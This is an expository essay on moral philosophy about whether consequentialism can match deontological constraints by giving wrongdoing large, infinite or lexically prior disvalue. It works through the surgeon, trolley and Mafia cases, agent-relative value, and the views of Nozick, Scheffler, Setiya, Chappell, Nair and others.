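# Can consequentialism forbid what deontology forbids by making wrongdoing very bad or infinitely bad?

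## The idea, and the surgeon who could kill one patient to save five

Consequentialism is the view that an act is permissible if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the best outcome. The standard example of their disagreement is a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five who are dying. If all that matters about the outcome is how many people survive, consequentialism implies that the surgeon should kill the healthy patient. Most people think this would be plainly wrong.

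Some philosophers have tried to settle the dispute by keeping consequentialism and changing what counts as part of the outcome. If the surgeon operates, the killing is part of what happens, so a consequentialist can count it as bad in its own right. It could be far worse than a death from disease, infinitely bad, or bad in a way that no number of lives saved can make up for. If the killing is bad enough, operating no longer has the best outcome, and consequentialism forbids the operation, as deontology does. The proposal involves decision theory, the study of rational choice, as well as ethics, because infinite or overriding badness has to fit into the calculations used to compare options with uncertain outcomes.

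### The case and the objection

The usual form of the surgeon's story comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985). Five patients will die today unless they get transplants. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and the fifth needs a heart. A young man in excellent health, with the right blood type, comes into the clinic for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him for his organs, and he politely declines. Thomson adds that this surgeon's transplants always succeed, so it is certain that one person will die if he cuts the young man up and five will die if he does not.

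Everyone Thomson asked about the case said that the surgeon may not operate. She had already asked the question in print in 1976, as Hallvard Lillehammer recounts in a later book also called *The Trolley Problem*, and she was building on a puzzle that Philippa Foot had raised in 1967. Howard Nye cites a 2007 article by John Mikhail in which 92 per cent of a diverse group of subjects also said that the transplant was wrong.

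Ordinary consequentialism favors the killing because it ranks outcomes by how well things go for the people in them. Utilitarianism, its best-known version, adds up everyone's happiness and suffering, and five people who go on living will normally have much more happiness between them than one. A utilitarian can reply that people who heard of the killing would stay away from clinics. But then whether the killing is wrong depends on whether anyone finds out. If the surgeon could pass the death off as a heart attack, utilitarianism would again favor the killing, and most people would still think it wrong.

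They object to what the surgeon does to the young man, who has said no. Foot's explanation was that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them, so killing is much worse than letting die. Thomson also considers Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means. It seems to fit, because the surgeon uses the young man's body, without his consent, to save the others.

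Deontologists put the objection in the form of a constraint, a rule against a type of act that holds even when breaking it would prevent more acts of that type. The usual example is a rule against killing the innocent. No amount of good can justify breaking an absolute constraint. *Deontology*, a chapter in a handbook of ethical theory, gives as examples the traditional Roman Catholic teaching that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person, and Kant's claim that it would be wrong to lie even to prevent a murder. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) adds Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong knowingly to punish someone for a crime he did not commit. Threshold deontology is milder, and holds that constraints give way when the good at stake is large enough. Absolute deontologists forbid the surgeon to operate, and so do threshold deontologists if their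 threshold is above five lives.

### The act as part of its outcome

Utilitarians tend to think of an act's outcome as whatever the act causes. On this view, the one death and five recoveries count, but the surgeon's act of cutting does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, the standard practice is now to define the outcome more broadly, as everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act. The outcome of operating then includes the fact that a surgeon has killed a patient who refused, as well as the five recoveries.

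The broad notion of an outcome doesn't help a theorist who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter, because the fact that a death was a killing adds no pain to it. The consequentialist must also reject hedonism, as G. E. Moore did in 1903 when he argued that pleasure is not the only thing good in itself. She can then hold that some types of act are bad in themselves. In 1948, A. C. Ewing held this view about breaking a promise. On this view, a broken promise makes the outcome worse even if it makes nobody less happy.

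The general procedure, called consequentializing, restates a non-consequentialist theory as an instruction to bring about the best outcome, with outcomes ranked so that the verdicts stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a theory on which right acts are those that accord with God's will, and God wills that people keep the Ten Commandments. The consequentialist counterpart ranks one outcome above another if and only if the agent keeps the commandments in the first and breaks one in the second. Anyone who always brings about the highest-ranked outcome will then behave exactly as the original theory requires. The example shows how easy the conversion can be, though the ranking is crude. It has only two levels, so it gives an agent no reason to prefer one innocent act to another, even if one would do much more good.

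The motive for consequentializing is that many people, including many who reject consequentialism, find something attractive in the idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome. S. Andrew Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, follows other writers in calling this the Compelling Idea. Rule consequentialism, which judges acts by the code of rules that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted it, can also condemn the surgeon, but it is incompatible with the Compelling Idea because it sometimes requires people to follow a rule when breaking it would have a better outcome. Consequentializers hope to condemn the surgeon and keep the idea, though it is a separate question whether reaching the right verdicts is enough if the reasons behind them differ.

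### How bad a killing has to be

The simplest way to forbid the operation is to give killing a large but finite weight. Suppose each death from disease counts −1 and each killing counts −w, where w covers both the victim's death and the badness of the act that caused it. If the surgeon operates, there is one killing and no other deaths, so the outcome's value is −w. If he refrains, five people die and the value is −5. Refraining is therefore better when w is above 5. At w = 5 the two outcomes tie and he may do either. At w = 1, where a killing is no worse than any other death, operating is better by four, the net saving of four lives that Thomson mentions. So for the operation to be forbidden, the act itself, apart from the death, has to be worse than four deaths.

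The same calculation applies if the surgeon could save any number of patients, n. The theory forbids the killing when n is less than w, leaves it optional when n equals w, and requires it when n is greater than w. This is close to threshold deontology, with w as the threshold. However, a deontologist may think that killing is optional past the threshold, whereas a single ranking of outcomes makes it optional only when there is an exact tie.

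Thomson's surgeon knows what each choice will bring. When an agent does not know, consequentialists usually compare the expected values of the acts, which they find by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. *Deontology* borrows an example from Donald Regan. One act has an even chance of producing ten units of good or none, and another is sure to produce nine. The expected value of the gamble is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent should take the sure nine, even if, unknown to her, the gamble would have produced ten. Suppose that each of the surgeon's transplants has only an 80 per cent chance of working. Operating then means one certain killing and, on average, one death among the five, for an expected value of −w − 1. Refraining gives −5. Killing is therefore the worse choice if w is above 4, and the lower the chance of success, the less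 weight the theory must give to killing in order to forbid it.

Huemer suggests measuring the weight of a moral reason by the quantity of some simple good needed to outweigh it. On that measure, if w is, say, 1,000, a killing is as bad as a thousand deaths from disease. This weight would forbid the surgeon to kill one patient to save five, but in other cases it has consequences that few people would accept. Suppose a coastguard crew can reach only one of two boats. On one, a man is about to murder a passenger. The other is a ferry sinking with 900 people on board. Stopping the murder leaves 900 deaths, worth −900, while saving the ferry leaves one killing, worth −1,000. On these figures, the crew ought to stop the murder and let the ferry sink.

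The trolley cases raise a different problem for w. A trolley whose brakes have failed is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. If he diverts it, the outcome is worth −w, and if he does nothing, it is worth −5. The surgeon's two outcomes have the same values. Yet Thomson thinks that the bystander may divert the trolley, and in Mikhail's survey, as Nye reports it, 90 per cent of subjects thought this permissible. No value of w gives the majority verdict in both cases. If w is more than 5, neither the bystander nor the surgeon may act, and if it is less than 5, both may.

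Thomson makes the same point without the numbers. Foot explained the surgeon's case by claiming that killing one is worse than letting five die, which here means that w is above 5. The explanation works for the trolley's driver, who kills the five himself if he fails to turn. His choice is between −w and −5w, so turning is better at any positive w. The explanation fails for the bystander, who would only be letting the five die. Thomson concludes that Foot's claim is false.

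A consequentialist can try to avoid this problem by attaching the heavy weight to a narrower type of act, such as killing a person in order to make use of him. Thomson suggests that an agent uses the one to save the five only if he could not have saved them had the one vanished beforehand. The surgeon meets this condition, since without the young man there are no organs. The bystander does not, since he could still turn the trolley onto an empty side track. But Thomson then changes the case so that the side track loops back to the main line, and only the workman's heavy body stops the trolley from running on into the five. The bystander now needs the workman, yet Thomson thinks he may still turn the trolley, because she cannot believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference. If she is right, the narrower type still includes a permissible killing. Deontologists face the same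 difficulty when they try to word their constraint, so the consequentialist strategy is no worse off here. But making wrongdoing very bad or infinitely bad does not resolve the difficulty, because the consequentialist has to know which killings are wrong before she can decide where to put the weight.

### Minus infinity and a pair of numbers

However large w is, it is finite, so enough deaths will outweigh it. A theorist who believes in an absolute constraint needs something stronger. Schroeder writes that the consequentializer can restate an absolute constraint against lying as, roughly, the claim that "each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies". For the surgeon, this means setting the value of the killing at minus infinity, which no finite good can offset. Refraining is worth −5 and operating is worth −∞, so he must refrain. He must also refrain if fifty or five thousand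 patients are waiting.

The words "her own" restrict the infinite badness to the lies of the person who is choosing, so a bystander need not see them as infinitely bad. Philosophers call this agent-relative value. The restriction would let the coastguard crew go to the ferry, since they would not be committing murder themselves by doing so. Schroeder thinks it still makes the view less plausible. An agent under a constraint against lying must count her own lie today as many times worse than someone else's lie, or than her own lie next week, and with an absolute constraint the difference becomes infinite. He quotes Christopher Woodard's complaint that such claims about the value of actions, taken by themselves, "would be very hard to believe".

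Minus infinity has an arithmetic of its own, in which three rules matter most:

- Adding any finite number leaves it unchanged: −∞ + 5 = −∞.
- Doubling it leaves it unchanged: 2 × −∞ = −∞.
- Multiplying it by any positive probability leaves it unchanged: 0.000001 × −∞ = −∞.

An absolutist wants the first rule, since it prevents the five recoveries from making up for the killing, but the other two come with it. By the second, an outcome in which the surgeon kills two people is no worse than one in which he kills one. By the third, an act with one chance in a million of killing somebody has the same expected value as a certain killing. Only a probability of exactly zero avoids this, by the usual convention that zero times infinity is zero. The sum of minus infinity and plus infinity is also undefined, so a theorist who makes killing infinitely bad should be wary of making anything else infinitely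 good.

The remaining device uses no infinite numbers. It describes each outcome by a pair of numbers and ranks the pairs by the first number, using the second only to break ties. Philosophers call such an ordering lexical priority, a term Huemer takes from John Rawls. For the surgeon, let the first number count killings and the second count all deaths, both with a minus sign. Operating gives (−1, −1) and refraining gives (0, −5). Refraining is better because 0 is greater than −1, whatever the second numbers are. The second numbers matter when comparing options that involve no killing. If a donor heart arrives from another hospital, the surgeon can save one patient without killing anyone, which gives (0, −4) and is better than (0, −5). The Ten Commandments ranking misses this difference because it ranks all innocent acts equally.

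Pairs also distinguish outcomes that would be equally bad if a killing were worth minus infinity. Two killings give a first entry of −2, which is worse than −1. If the surgeon kills the young man and saves the five, the outcome is worth (−1, −1), and if he kills him but lets the organs spoil, it is worth (−1, −6). The pairs rightly rank the first outcome higher. With minus infinity, both are worth −∞, so the five extra deaths make no difference.

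| Value given to killing | Operate | Refrain | Patients saved that would make the killing permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as any other death (w = 1) | −1 | −5 | 1 or more |
| Large finite weight (w = 1,000) | −1,000 | −5 | 1,000 or more |
| Minus infinity | −∞ | −5 | No number |
| Lexical pair (killings, deaths) | (−1, −1) | (0, −5) | No number |

Huemer's general definition of a lexical priority view covers the last two rows. On such a view, some reason for or against acting takes precedence over the reason to promote some good, no matter how much of that good there is. Mathematicians would say that such a view lacks the Archimedean property, by which a small amount, added to itself enough times, eventually exceeds any large one. Of the three devices, only the finite weight has this property.

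If agents have perfect knowledge and no choice can affect more than N lives, a consequentialist can get an absolute constraint by giving killing a large but finite weight w. Any w greater than N ranks every pair of options just as the lexical pair does, because no possible saving of lives is large enough to make up for one extra killing.

### Older claims of the same shape

The idea that one kind of good or evil can outweigh any amount of another is much older than the technical terms for it. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, is usually read as holding that no amount of bodily pleasure could be as good as enough intellectual pleasure, though some scholars dispute this reading. Huemer lists several other views of this kind, including one about wrongdoing, which is closer to the surgeon's case.

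In 1850 John Henry Newman, an English theologian who had left the Anglican Church for the Roman Catholic, lectured to Anglicans who were put off by the backwardness of Catholic countries. He answered in *The Social State of Catholic Countries* (reproduced on Newman Reader) that the Church's purpose is not material progress. He said the Church holds that it would be better for the sun and moon to fall from the sky, and for all the millions on earth to starve in agony, than for one soul to commit "one single venial sin". A venial sin is a minor one, and his examples are a deliberate untruth that harms nobody and the theft of a farthing. He adds the qualification "so far as temporal affliction goes", so his claim is that the sin is worse than any amount of earthly suffering.

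Huemer classes this as a lexical view, and the rest of the lecture supports him. Newman calls the action of the world and the action of the soul "simply incommensurate", but he still compares them, and always puts the soul first. He says the Church would sooner save one bandit in Calabria than build a hundred railway lines through Italy. He also says that sins differ in gravity, and that the Church takes great care to tell the graver from the lighter. If every sin were worth minus infinity, a grave sin would be no worse than a trivial one, whereas sins can differ in gravity if they are counted in the first entry of a pair.

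The philosopher W. D. Ross changed his mind in print about whether virtue and pleasure lie on a single scale of value. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he wrote that "no amount of pleasure is equal to any amount of virtue". He thought that both were on the same scale, but that virtue began at a point higher than pleasure ever reaches (Anthony Skelton quotes the passage in full in *Heterarchy and Hierarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good*, 2024). Nine years later, in a lecture that the Gifford Archives publish as *The Nature of Goodness*, Ross said that this view was impossible and that he should have seen so earlier. If pleasure and virtue were on one scale, then an intense enough pleasure, shared by enough people or lasting long enough, would counterbalance a small amount of virtue. The 1930 view could survive only if the value of pleasure had a limit that extra people and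 extra time could not raise.

Ross still gave virtue priority, but he stopped placing all goods on a single scale. He now held that virtuous action and intellectual activity are good in the sense that they are worthy of admiration, while other people's innocent pleasures are good in the sense that it is right to take satisfaction in them. Things that are good in different senses cannot be measured on a common scale, so no sum of pleasures can equal a virtue, and one can still believe that the duty to produce the first kind of good always comes before the duty to produce the second. Ross thus replaced a large finite weight with a pair of numbers, because he saw that if virtue were only finitely better than pleasure, enough pleasure would outweigh it.

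Skelton does not accept either version of the priority. He argues that preventing a great deal of pain seems to more than make up for a small loss of virtue. He also finds Ross's argument for the priority weak. In 1930 Ross reasoned that virtue must be infinitely superior to pleasure because people habitually feel a duty to be morally good but seldom if ever feel a duty to get pleasure for themselves. Yet earlier in the same book he had decided that there is a duty to get pleasure for oneself. Skelton objects that even if there were no such duty, it would not follow that virtue is infinitely better than pleasure.

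Ross ranked virtue above any amount of pleasure, but that ranking would not have told him what to think of the surgeon either. He held that an action's value in itself comes entirely from its motive, and Thomson's surgeon, though he acts wrongly, means well in trying to save five lives. Ross's duty not to harm people does count against the surgeon, but it is much more flexible than the ranking of virtue. Ross called this duty prima facie, meaning that it always counts but other considerations can outweigh it. He thought that one may not harm one person to keep two others from harm, but that a good above some threshold can justify doing harm.

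## Killing one person to stop five killings by others

Suppose that murderers, rather than disease, threaten the surgeon's five patients. In a case from N. R. Howard's *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* (2022), the Mafia are certain to kill five innocent strangers unless you kill a sixth, and killing the sixth is certain to stop them. Most people think that you still may not kill, and this is the situation that defines a constraint. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, explains the intuition by saying that you are obliged not to kill, just as the others are, and that preventing them from breaking their obligation does not justify you in breaking yours.

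Treating killing as very bad can explain why the surgeon must not operate. But Richard Yetter Chappell points out in *Illustrating the Paradox of Deontology* (2016) that it doesn't explain why killing one person to stop five killings would be wrong, because anyone who thinks murder is that terrible would seem to have every reason to want fewer murders. The table gives the values if a killing is equally bad from everyone's point of view, whoever commits it.

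| Value given to every killing | Kill the one | Refrain, so that the Mafia kill five | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as any other death (w = 1) | −1 | −5 | You must kill |
| Large finite weight (w = 1,000) | −1,000 | −5,000 | You must kill |
| Minus infinity | −∞ | −∞ | You may do either |
| Lexical pair (killings, deaths) | (−1, −1) | (−5, −5) | You must kill |

With a finite weight w, killing has a value of −w and refusing to kill has a value of −5w, so killing is better by 4w. Raising w makes matters worse for the deontologist, because the advantage of killing grows from the equivalent of four deaths at w = 1 to four thousand at w = 1,000. The lexical pair also ranks killing as better, on its first entry alone, because −1 is greater than −5.

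Giving each murder a value of minus infinity does a little better, since five times minus infinity is still minus infinity and the two options tie. But a consequentialist may choose either of two tied options, so you may still kill the one. You may also kill five people to stop one murder, since those options tie too. The surgeon's options also tie. Someone will commit a murder somewhere today whatever he does, so if every murder is infinitely bad from his point of view, the outcome is worth −∞ whether he operates or not. The earlier verdict against him depended on leaving other people's killings out of the sum.

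### Minimizing violations or respecting a constraint

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick distinguished two ways a moral theory can treat rights. It can include minimizing the weighted total of rights violations in its goal. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" and saw that it would require an agent to violate one person's rights whenever doing so lowered the total. Alternatively, a theory can treat rights as side constraints, which limit what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal. Someone who accepts a side constraint against killing rules out killing without comparing her one killing with the Mafia's five, and does what good she can with her remaining options.

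Nozick asked whether it was irrational to accept a side constraint against violating rights instead of trying to minimize violations. He gave the Kantian answer that each person is a separate individual with one life, and that no larger social being bears the loss when one dies and enjoys the benefit when five live. Killing the one for the sake of the five uses him for other people's good.

Samuel Scheffler was not satisfied with such answers. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) and later papers, he asked how it could be rational to forbid an objectionable act when doing it would reduce the total number of equally objectionable acts and have no other relevant effect. The five people the Mafia will kill are also separate individuals, each with one life. They share whatever feature of the one makes it terrible to kill him, so that feature seems to support saving as many of the six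 as possible.

Scheffler departed from orthodox consequentialism by holding that people may sometimes put their own projects ahead of the best outcome. In *A Fault Line in Ethical Theory*, Shyam Nair explains why such permissions are less puzzling than constraints. A person who may pursue her own projects may still do what is best, whereas a constraint seems to forbid her to do what is best, and so seems to conflict with the Compelling Idea that bringing about the best outcome is always permissible. Scheffler suspected that constraints were "intuitions in search of a foundation", a phrase that Nair quotes.

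Nozick had also considered, in a footnote, how a theorist might turn a side constraint back into a goal. Each agent could give infinite negative weight to his own violations of rights and only ordinary weight to everyone else's. Nozick thought this was a gimmick and wanted to define goal-based theories so as to exclude it, but other philosophers took the idea seriously.

### A separate ranking for each agent

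Amartya Sen developed agent-relative consequentialism in his 1982 article *Rights and Agency*, which Nair treats as its founding text. On Sen's view, the value of an outcome can depend on who is evaluating it, so someone who would be the killer in an outcome may rank it differently than a spectator would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the approach with a case in which Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, but Abe has a special responsibility for his own promise, which gives him a reason to prefer the outcome in which he keeps it and they break theirs.

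In the Mafia case, let m be the badness, from your point of view, of a killing that you commit, and let k be the badness, from the same point of view, of a killing by someone else. Killing the sixth stranger is worth −m and refraining is worth −5k, so the theory forbids you to kill only if

m > 5k.

Your one killing must be worse for you than five killings by others. If m is how bad your own killing is for you and k is how bad a killing by someone else is for you, the theory needs m > nk to forbid killing when it would prevent n killings by others. If k = 1 and m = 1,000, the constraint holds until you could prevent a thousand killings, then gives way, as in threshold deontology. For an absolute constraint, m can be infinite while k stays finite, so you compare −∞ with −5 and no longer have a tie. Or the first number in a lexical pair can count only your own killings, so that killing is worth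 (−1, −1) and refraining (0, −5). All of these devices work because the extra weight on your own killings falls on only one side of the comparison. If the five later killings would also be yours, it falls on both sides. A finite weight or a lexical pair then requires you to kill now, while an infinite weight gives a tie and so permits it.

It might seem simpler to make every killing so bad that nobody may commit one, and to leave the agents out of it. Howard presents an argument by Mark Schroeder (a different philosopher from S. Andrew Schroeder) that this leads to a contradiction. Hans, Franz and Jens must each decide whether to kill someone in order to prevent the other two from killing. If one ranking serves all three men, it has to meet these conditions:

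- Hans may not kill, so the outcome in which Franz and Jens kill is better than the one in which only Hans does.
- More killing is worse, so the outcome in which only Hans kills is better than the one in which Hans and Franz both do.
- Jens may not kill, so the outcome in which Hans and Franz kill is better than the one in which only Jens does.
- More killing is worse, so the outcome in which only Jens kills is better than the one in which Franz and Jens both do.

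The chain begins and ends with the same outcome, so that outcome would have to be better than itself. If each man has his own ranking, the contradiction disappears, because the first condition applies to Hans's ranking and the third to Jens's.

Defenders of separate rankings say that such rankings are familiar from ordinary life. In an example from James Dreier, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it seems fitting for me to prefer my children's safety to your children's, and for you to prefer the reverse. Douglas Portmore builds a moral theory on such preferences. He holds that what an agent may do depends on which outcome she has most reason to prefer, and he describes commonsense morality as giving each of us a different aim, such as minimizing our own broken promises. In *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, he also argues that this kind of framework accommodates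 constraints more plausibly than side constraints do.

Dreier's comparison supports the claim that rankings can differ between people, but not that they differ over killing. My preference for my children comes from my relationship with them. The sixth stranger is no closer to me than the other five, and my only special relationship in the case is with my own act. Separately, Mark Schroeder doubts that anyone understands "good relative to me" as something different from "good for me".

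### Whether one ranking could serve everyone

In *Act and value*, Oddie and Milne (1991) prove a theorem that seems to show that separate rankings are unnecessary. They assume that there are finitely many agents and times, and possibly infinitely many worlds. At each time in each world, an agent has finitely many acts open to her, and each act has finitely many possible outcomes with definite probabilities. They also assume that "better than" has the usual structure of an ordering, so that an outcome that beats a second one also beats whatever the second one beats. They prove that for any set of verdicts about which acts are required, permitted or forbidden, there is a single ranking of outcomes, the same for every agent, on which the required acts are just those with the highest expected value.

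A single choice shows why rankings of this kind are available. If we count the act as part of its outcome, no outcome belongs to two acts. We can then give the value 1 to every outcome of a permitted act and 0 to every outcome of a forbidden one, so a permitted act has expected value 1 and a forbidden act 0, whatever the probabilities. The problem is harder with many agents, because the outcome of my act may also be the outcome of yours, but the theorem covers those cases too.

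Nair first considers a case devised by Campbell Brown in which the overlap is complete. If either Mary or Sally murders, the other does not, and if either refrains, the other murders. The only possible outcomes are therefore that Mary murders or that Sally does. Common sense forbids each woman to murder. But consequentialism permits Mary to murder if the outcome in which she does is better, permits Sally to murder if the other outcome is better, and permits either woman to murder if the outcomes tie. No ranking of the outcomes matches common sense, so Oddie and Milne's theorem can hold only if such cases involve no genuine action, which Nair finds implausible.

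The case does less damage than it appears to, because it is natural to rank its two outcomes as tied. If they tie, neither woman is forbidden to bring about an outcome better than any alternative, so the Compelling Idea survives. The case then refutes only the stronger claim that an act is permissible whenever no alternative has a better outcome. To conflict with the Compelling Idea itself, Nair needs a case in which the outcomes cannot tie.

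Nair constructs a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each choose rationally end up with a result that both like less than another they could have had. A and B do not know of each other's existence. Each has hired three assassins to kill three innocent people, and each sits in a room with a button. An automatic email calls off some of the assassins, depending on who pushes their button. The table gives the number of murders each person then commits.

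| | B does not push | B pushes |
|---|---|---|
| A does not push | A 1, B 1 | A 3, B 0 |
| A pushes | A 0, B 3 | A 2, B 2 |

If neither A nor B pushes, A commits one murder and so prevents two of B's. If B pushes and A does not, A commits one extra murder and again prevents two of B's. Under a constraint against murder, A must therefore push whatever B does, and by the same reasoning so must B.

For a consequentialist with one ranking to agree, the outcome in which both push must be better than the one in which only one does, which must be better than the one in which neither does. Four murders would then have to be better than two. Because a theorist might value outcomes in unusual ways, Nair argues against this ranking from a principle he calls Unanimity rather than from the number of murders. On this principle, if every agent ought to prefer one outcome to another, the first is better.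 Both A and B ought to prefer one murder each to two murders each, even if each cares far more about his own murders than about the other's. By Unanimity, the outcome in which neither pushes is therefore better than the one in which both do, so no ranking of outcomes by goodness can produce the constraint.

The theorem still holds, but Nair thinks it proves less than it appears to. Its assumptions about "better than" are so weak that "worse than" satisfies them too. By the same proof, an absurd theory on which agents have most reason to do whatever has the worst expected outcome can reproduce any verdicts one likes, given a suitable ranking. The theory is still false, because it implies that I have more reason to punch John in the face than not to. A ranking on which leaving John alone is the worse outcome would avoid this verdict, but it would not rank outcomes by how good they are. In the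 same way, Oddie and Milne show that some ordering of outcomes would forbid the killing, but not that it orders them by how good they are.

Separate rankings give the constraint's verdict in the case of the buttons. Suppose A counts each of his own murders as −10 and each of B's as −1. A then values the outcome at −3 if he alone pushes, −11 if neither does, −22 if both do, and −30 if B alone does, so he should push whatever B does. B should push as well, and as a result each commits two murders, which both of them rank below committing one each. Derek Parfit argued that no moral theory should direct people to such a result. Nair takes no side on whether constraints are real, so Parfit's argument remains an objection for anyone who accepts them, with or without a ranking.

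Howard tries to keep one ranking for everyone by distinguishing outcomes more finely. On his view, what matters to an agent's choice is how she thinks of an outcome. Lois Lane needs to be rescued from an alien attack and can make one phone call, to Clark Kent or to Superman. They are the same man, but she does not know that, so given what she believes, calling Clark would be a mistake. Howard thinks that "I kill" and "Franz kills" can differ in a similar way when I am Franz. Only I can entertain the outcome in which I kill from the inside, so it is an option only for me. A single ranking can then put every "I kill" below every outcome in which two other people kill. This gives the right verdict for Hans, Franz and Jens, and it avoids the contradiction because "Jens kills" as Hans thinks of it is a different outcome from "I kill" as Jens thinks of it.

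Howard says that he has shown only that the ranking is coherent and has not yet justified it. The ranking also leaves a spectator in much the same position as agent-relative value did. She thinks of Franz in the third person, so the special badness of "I kill" gives her no reason to rank one killing by Franz as worse than two killings by Hans and Jens.

### What an onlooker should want

Kieran Setiya's *Must Consequentialists Kill?* (2018) challenges the assumption that a spectator ranks the outcomes differently from the agent. He defines consequentialism by two theses, which Chappell quotes in *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017): you should perform an action whose consequences you should prefer to those of the alternatives, and descriptions that make no reference to you settle which consequences you should prefer. Setiya accepts both and still denies that you should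 kill. He argues that if it is wrong to kill one person to save others, you should not want anyone else to do it either. So the spectator and the agent should both prefer the Mafia killing five to somebody killing one to stop them. Tom Dougherty (2013) had also tried to combine constraints with values that are the same for everyone.

The view must hold that a narrower kind of act than killing is terrible, such as killing as a means to preventing greater harm. If killing as such were terrible, the table at the start of this section would apply. Portmore states and rejects one version of the view in a footnote to *Consequentializing Constraints*. On this version, agents must minimize the breaking of promises in order to prevent other broken promises, and must put this aim ahead of minimizing broken promises in general.

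In *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017), Chappell objects that the problem comes back one level up. On Setiya's view, one killing to prevent five ordinary killings is worse than the five. Suppose five people are each about to kill someone to prevent five ordinary killings, and you can stop them only by killing someone yourself. If you should refrain, your killing must be worse than all five of theirs, and so worse than twenty-five ordinary killings. One level higher, a killing must be worse than 125. The badness of a killing then grows with the amount of good it does. Chappell finds this hard to believe, since killing a man to help others does not seem worse than killing him for selfish reasons.

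Setiya says that if the only way to save five people is to kill a sixth, the situation is already as bad as one in which the five are going to be killed, and killing the sixth makes it worse. One killing to prevent five is therefore worse than five killings, because it "starts out worse and then declines". Angra, a commenter on Chappell's essay, took this to mean that killing one to prevent five is about as bad as six killings, which would stop the badness from multiplying. Chappell found this reading plausible but thought it odd that the harm to the five should still count after they have been saved. Another commenter, defending Setiya, replied that such conclusions sound strange only because people assume that the badness of an outcome is a function of the badness of its parts. If one asks only what a spectator should prefer, the commenter thought, the claims are as plausible as the verdicts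 about action behind them. Cox and Hammerton (2021), in *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints*, argue on other grounds that his proposal fails to capture all the features of constraints.

Chappell returned to the matter in *Preference and Prevention* (2025), which he summarizes in *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*. He calls a deontologist robust if she thinks that spectators, too, should want people to respect constraints, and quiet if she thinks that constraints concern only the agent. Setiya's position is robust. Chappell argues that every robust position leads to a contradiction, and to show it he compares four outcomes:

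- Five Killings: the agent refrains, and murderers kill five people.
- One Killing to Prevent Five: the agent kills one person, and the five survive.
- Failed Prevention: the agent kills one person to save the five, but the murderers kill them anyway.
- Six Killings: six people die in ordinary murders.

Robust deontologists hold that a spectator may prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five. But suppose the agent has already killed the one, and all that remains open is whether the other five die. Since five murders are at stake, a decent spectator should want the rescue to succeed more strongly than she would want to avoid a single ordinary murder. So One Killing to Prevent Five is better than Failed Prevention, in which the five are murdered anyway, by more than the badness of one murder. Chappell then assumes that Failed Prevention is at least as good as Six Killings, as both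 involve six murders. It follows that a spectator may prefer Five Killings to Six Killings by more than the badness of one murder, even though the two differ by exactly one murder.

A robust deontologist can respond in two main ways. She can say that Failed Prevention is worse than Six Killings because killing somebody as a means is worse than an ordinary murder. She must then accept that a man who kills one person in a failed attempt to save five does something worse than a man who kills for pleasure. Or she can deny that it matters so much whether the rescue succeeds. Chappell thinks that Setiya is committed to this, and that it shows too little concern for five people who could be saved without further harm. Once the one person has been killed, it is hard to see how an onlooker could fail to hope strongly that the five live.

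If value is agent-relative, the argument does not undermine the agent's own ranking. Suppose again that she counts her own killing as −10 and each killing by others as −1. Five Killings is then worth −5 to her, One Killing to Prevent Five −10, and Failed Prevention −15. She prefers to refrain, but if she does kill, she strongly prefers that the rescue succeed. These preferences are consistent because her own killing makes Failed Prevention worse than Five Killings by 10 in her ranking, not by 1.

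The drawback of this escape is that it makes the position quiet. The spectator gives every killing the same weight, so she should hope that the agent does wrong. Chappell thinks this is a serious defect. He argues that if human dignity forbids using the one as a means, a bystander should respect that dignity too, and not cheer on the person who violates it. He also thinks it absurd that a fully informed agent could be required to act against an ideal spectator's wishes. Quiet deontologists should want other people to be successful consequentialists, so Chappell finds it irrational of them to campaign against consequentialism, as they often do. A commenter replied that they could have a good reason to campaign, because in real life people who break rules for the greater good seldom achieve it. Chappell broadly agreed, but doubted that this would extend to public policy.

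Quiet duties may be less strange than he suggests. If a mother ought to rescue her own child rather than two others, an impartial spectator may well wish that she had rescued the two. Yet few people conclude that she has no duty to rescue her child. But this reply fits family duties better than killing. The mother's reason comes from a bond that the spectator does not share, while the reason not to kill the sixth stranger seems to come from something about him that anyone can recognize.

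### Separate moral accounts

Schuessler (2020), in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, thinks deontologists should not have accepted agent-relative value because it gets their reasons wrong. In an ethics like Kant's, my truthfulness is no more valuable than yours. Agent-relative value also invites the complaint that deontologists care too much about their own moral purity. If refusing to torture is right because my torturing is especially bad relative to me, I seem to be protecting my own moral record while other people suffer.

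Schuessler instead lets everyone agree on the value of each act but divides up the responsibility. A mature person is accountable for her own actions, not for those of other mature people. He compares moral agents to managers in a firm who each look after one client account. The money belongs to the firm and is worth the same in every account, but a manager may not run up heavy losses in her own account to spare a colleague larger ones. Let each violation be worth −v, and let p be the small credit an agent earns by trying permissible means of prevention, such as warning or dissuading the wrongdoers. If she tries them and does nothing more, her account stands at p. If she goes on to commit one violation to prevent two, it stands at p − v. The −2v she could have prevented belongs on the wrongdoers' accounts, so it does not count in favor of her violation.

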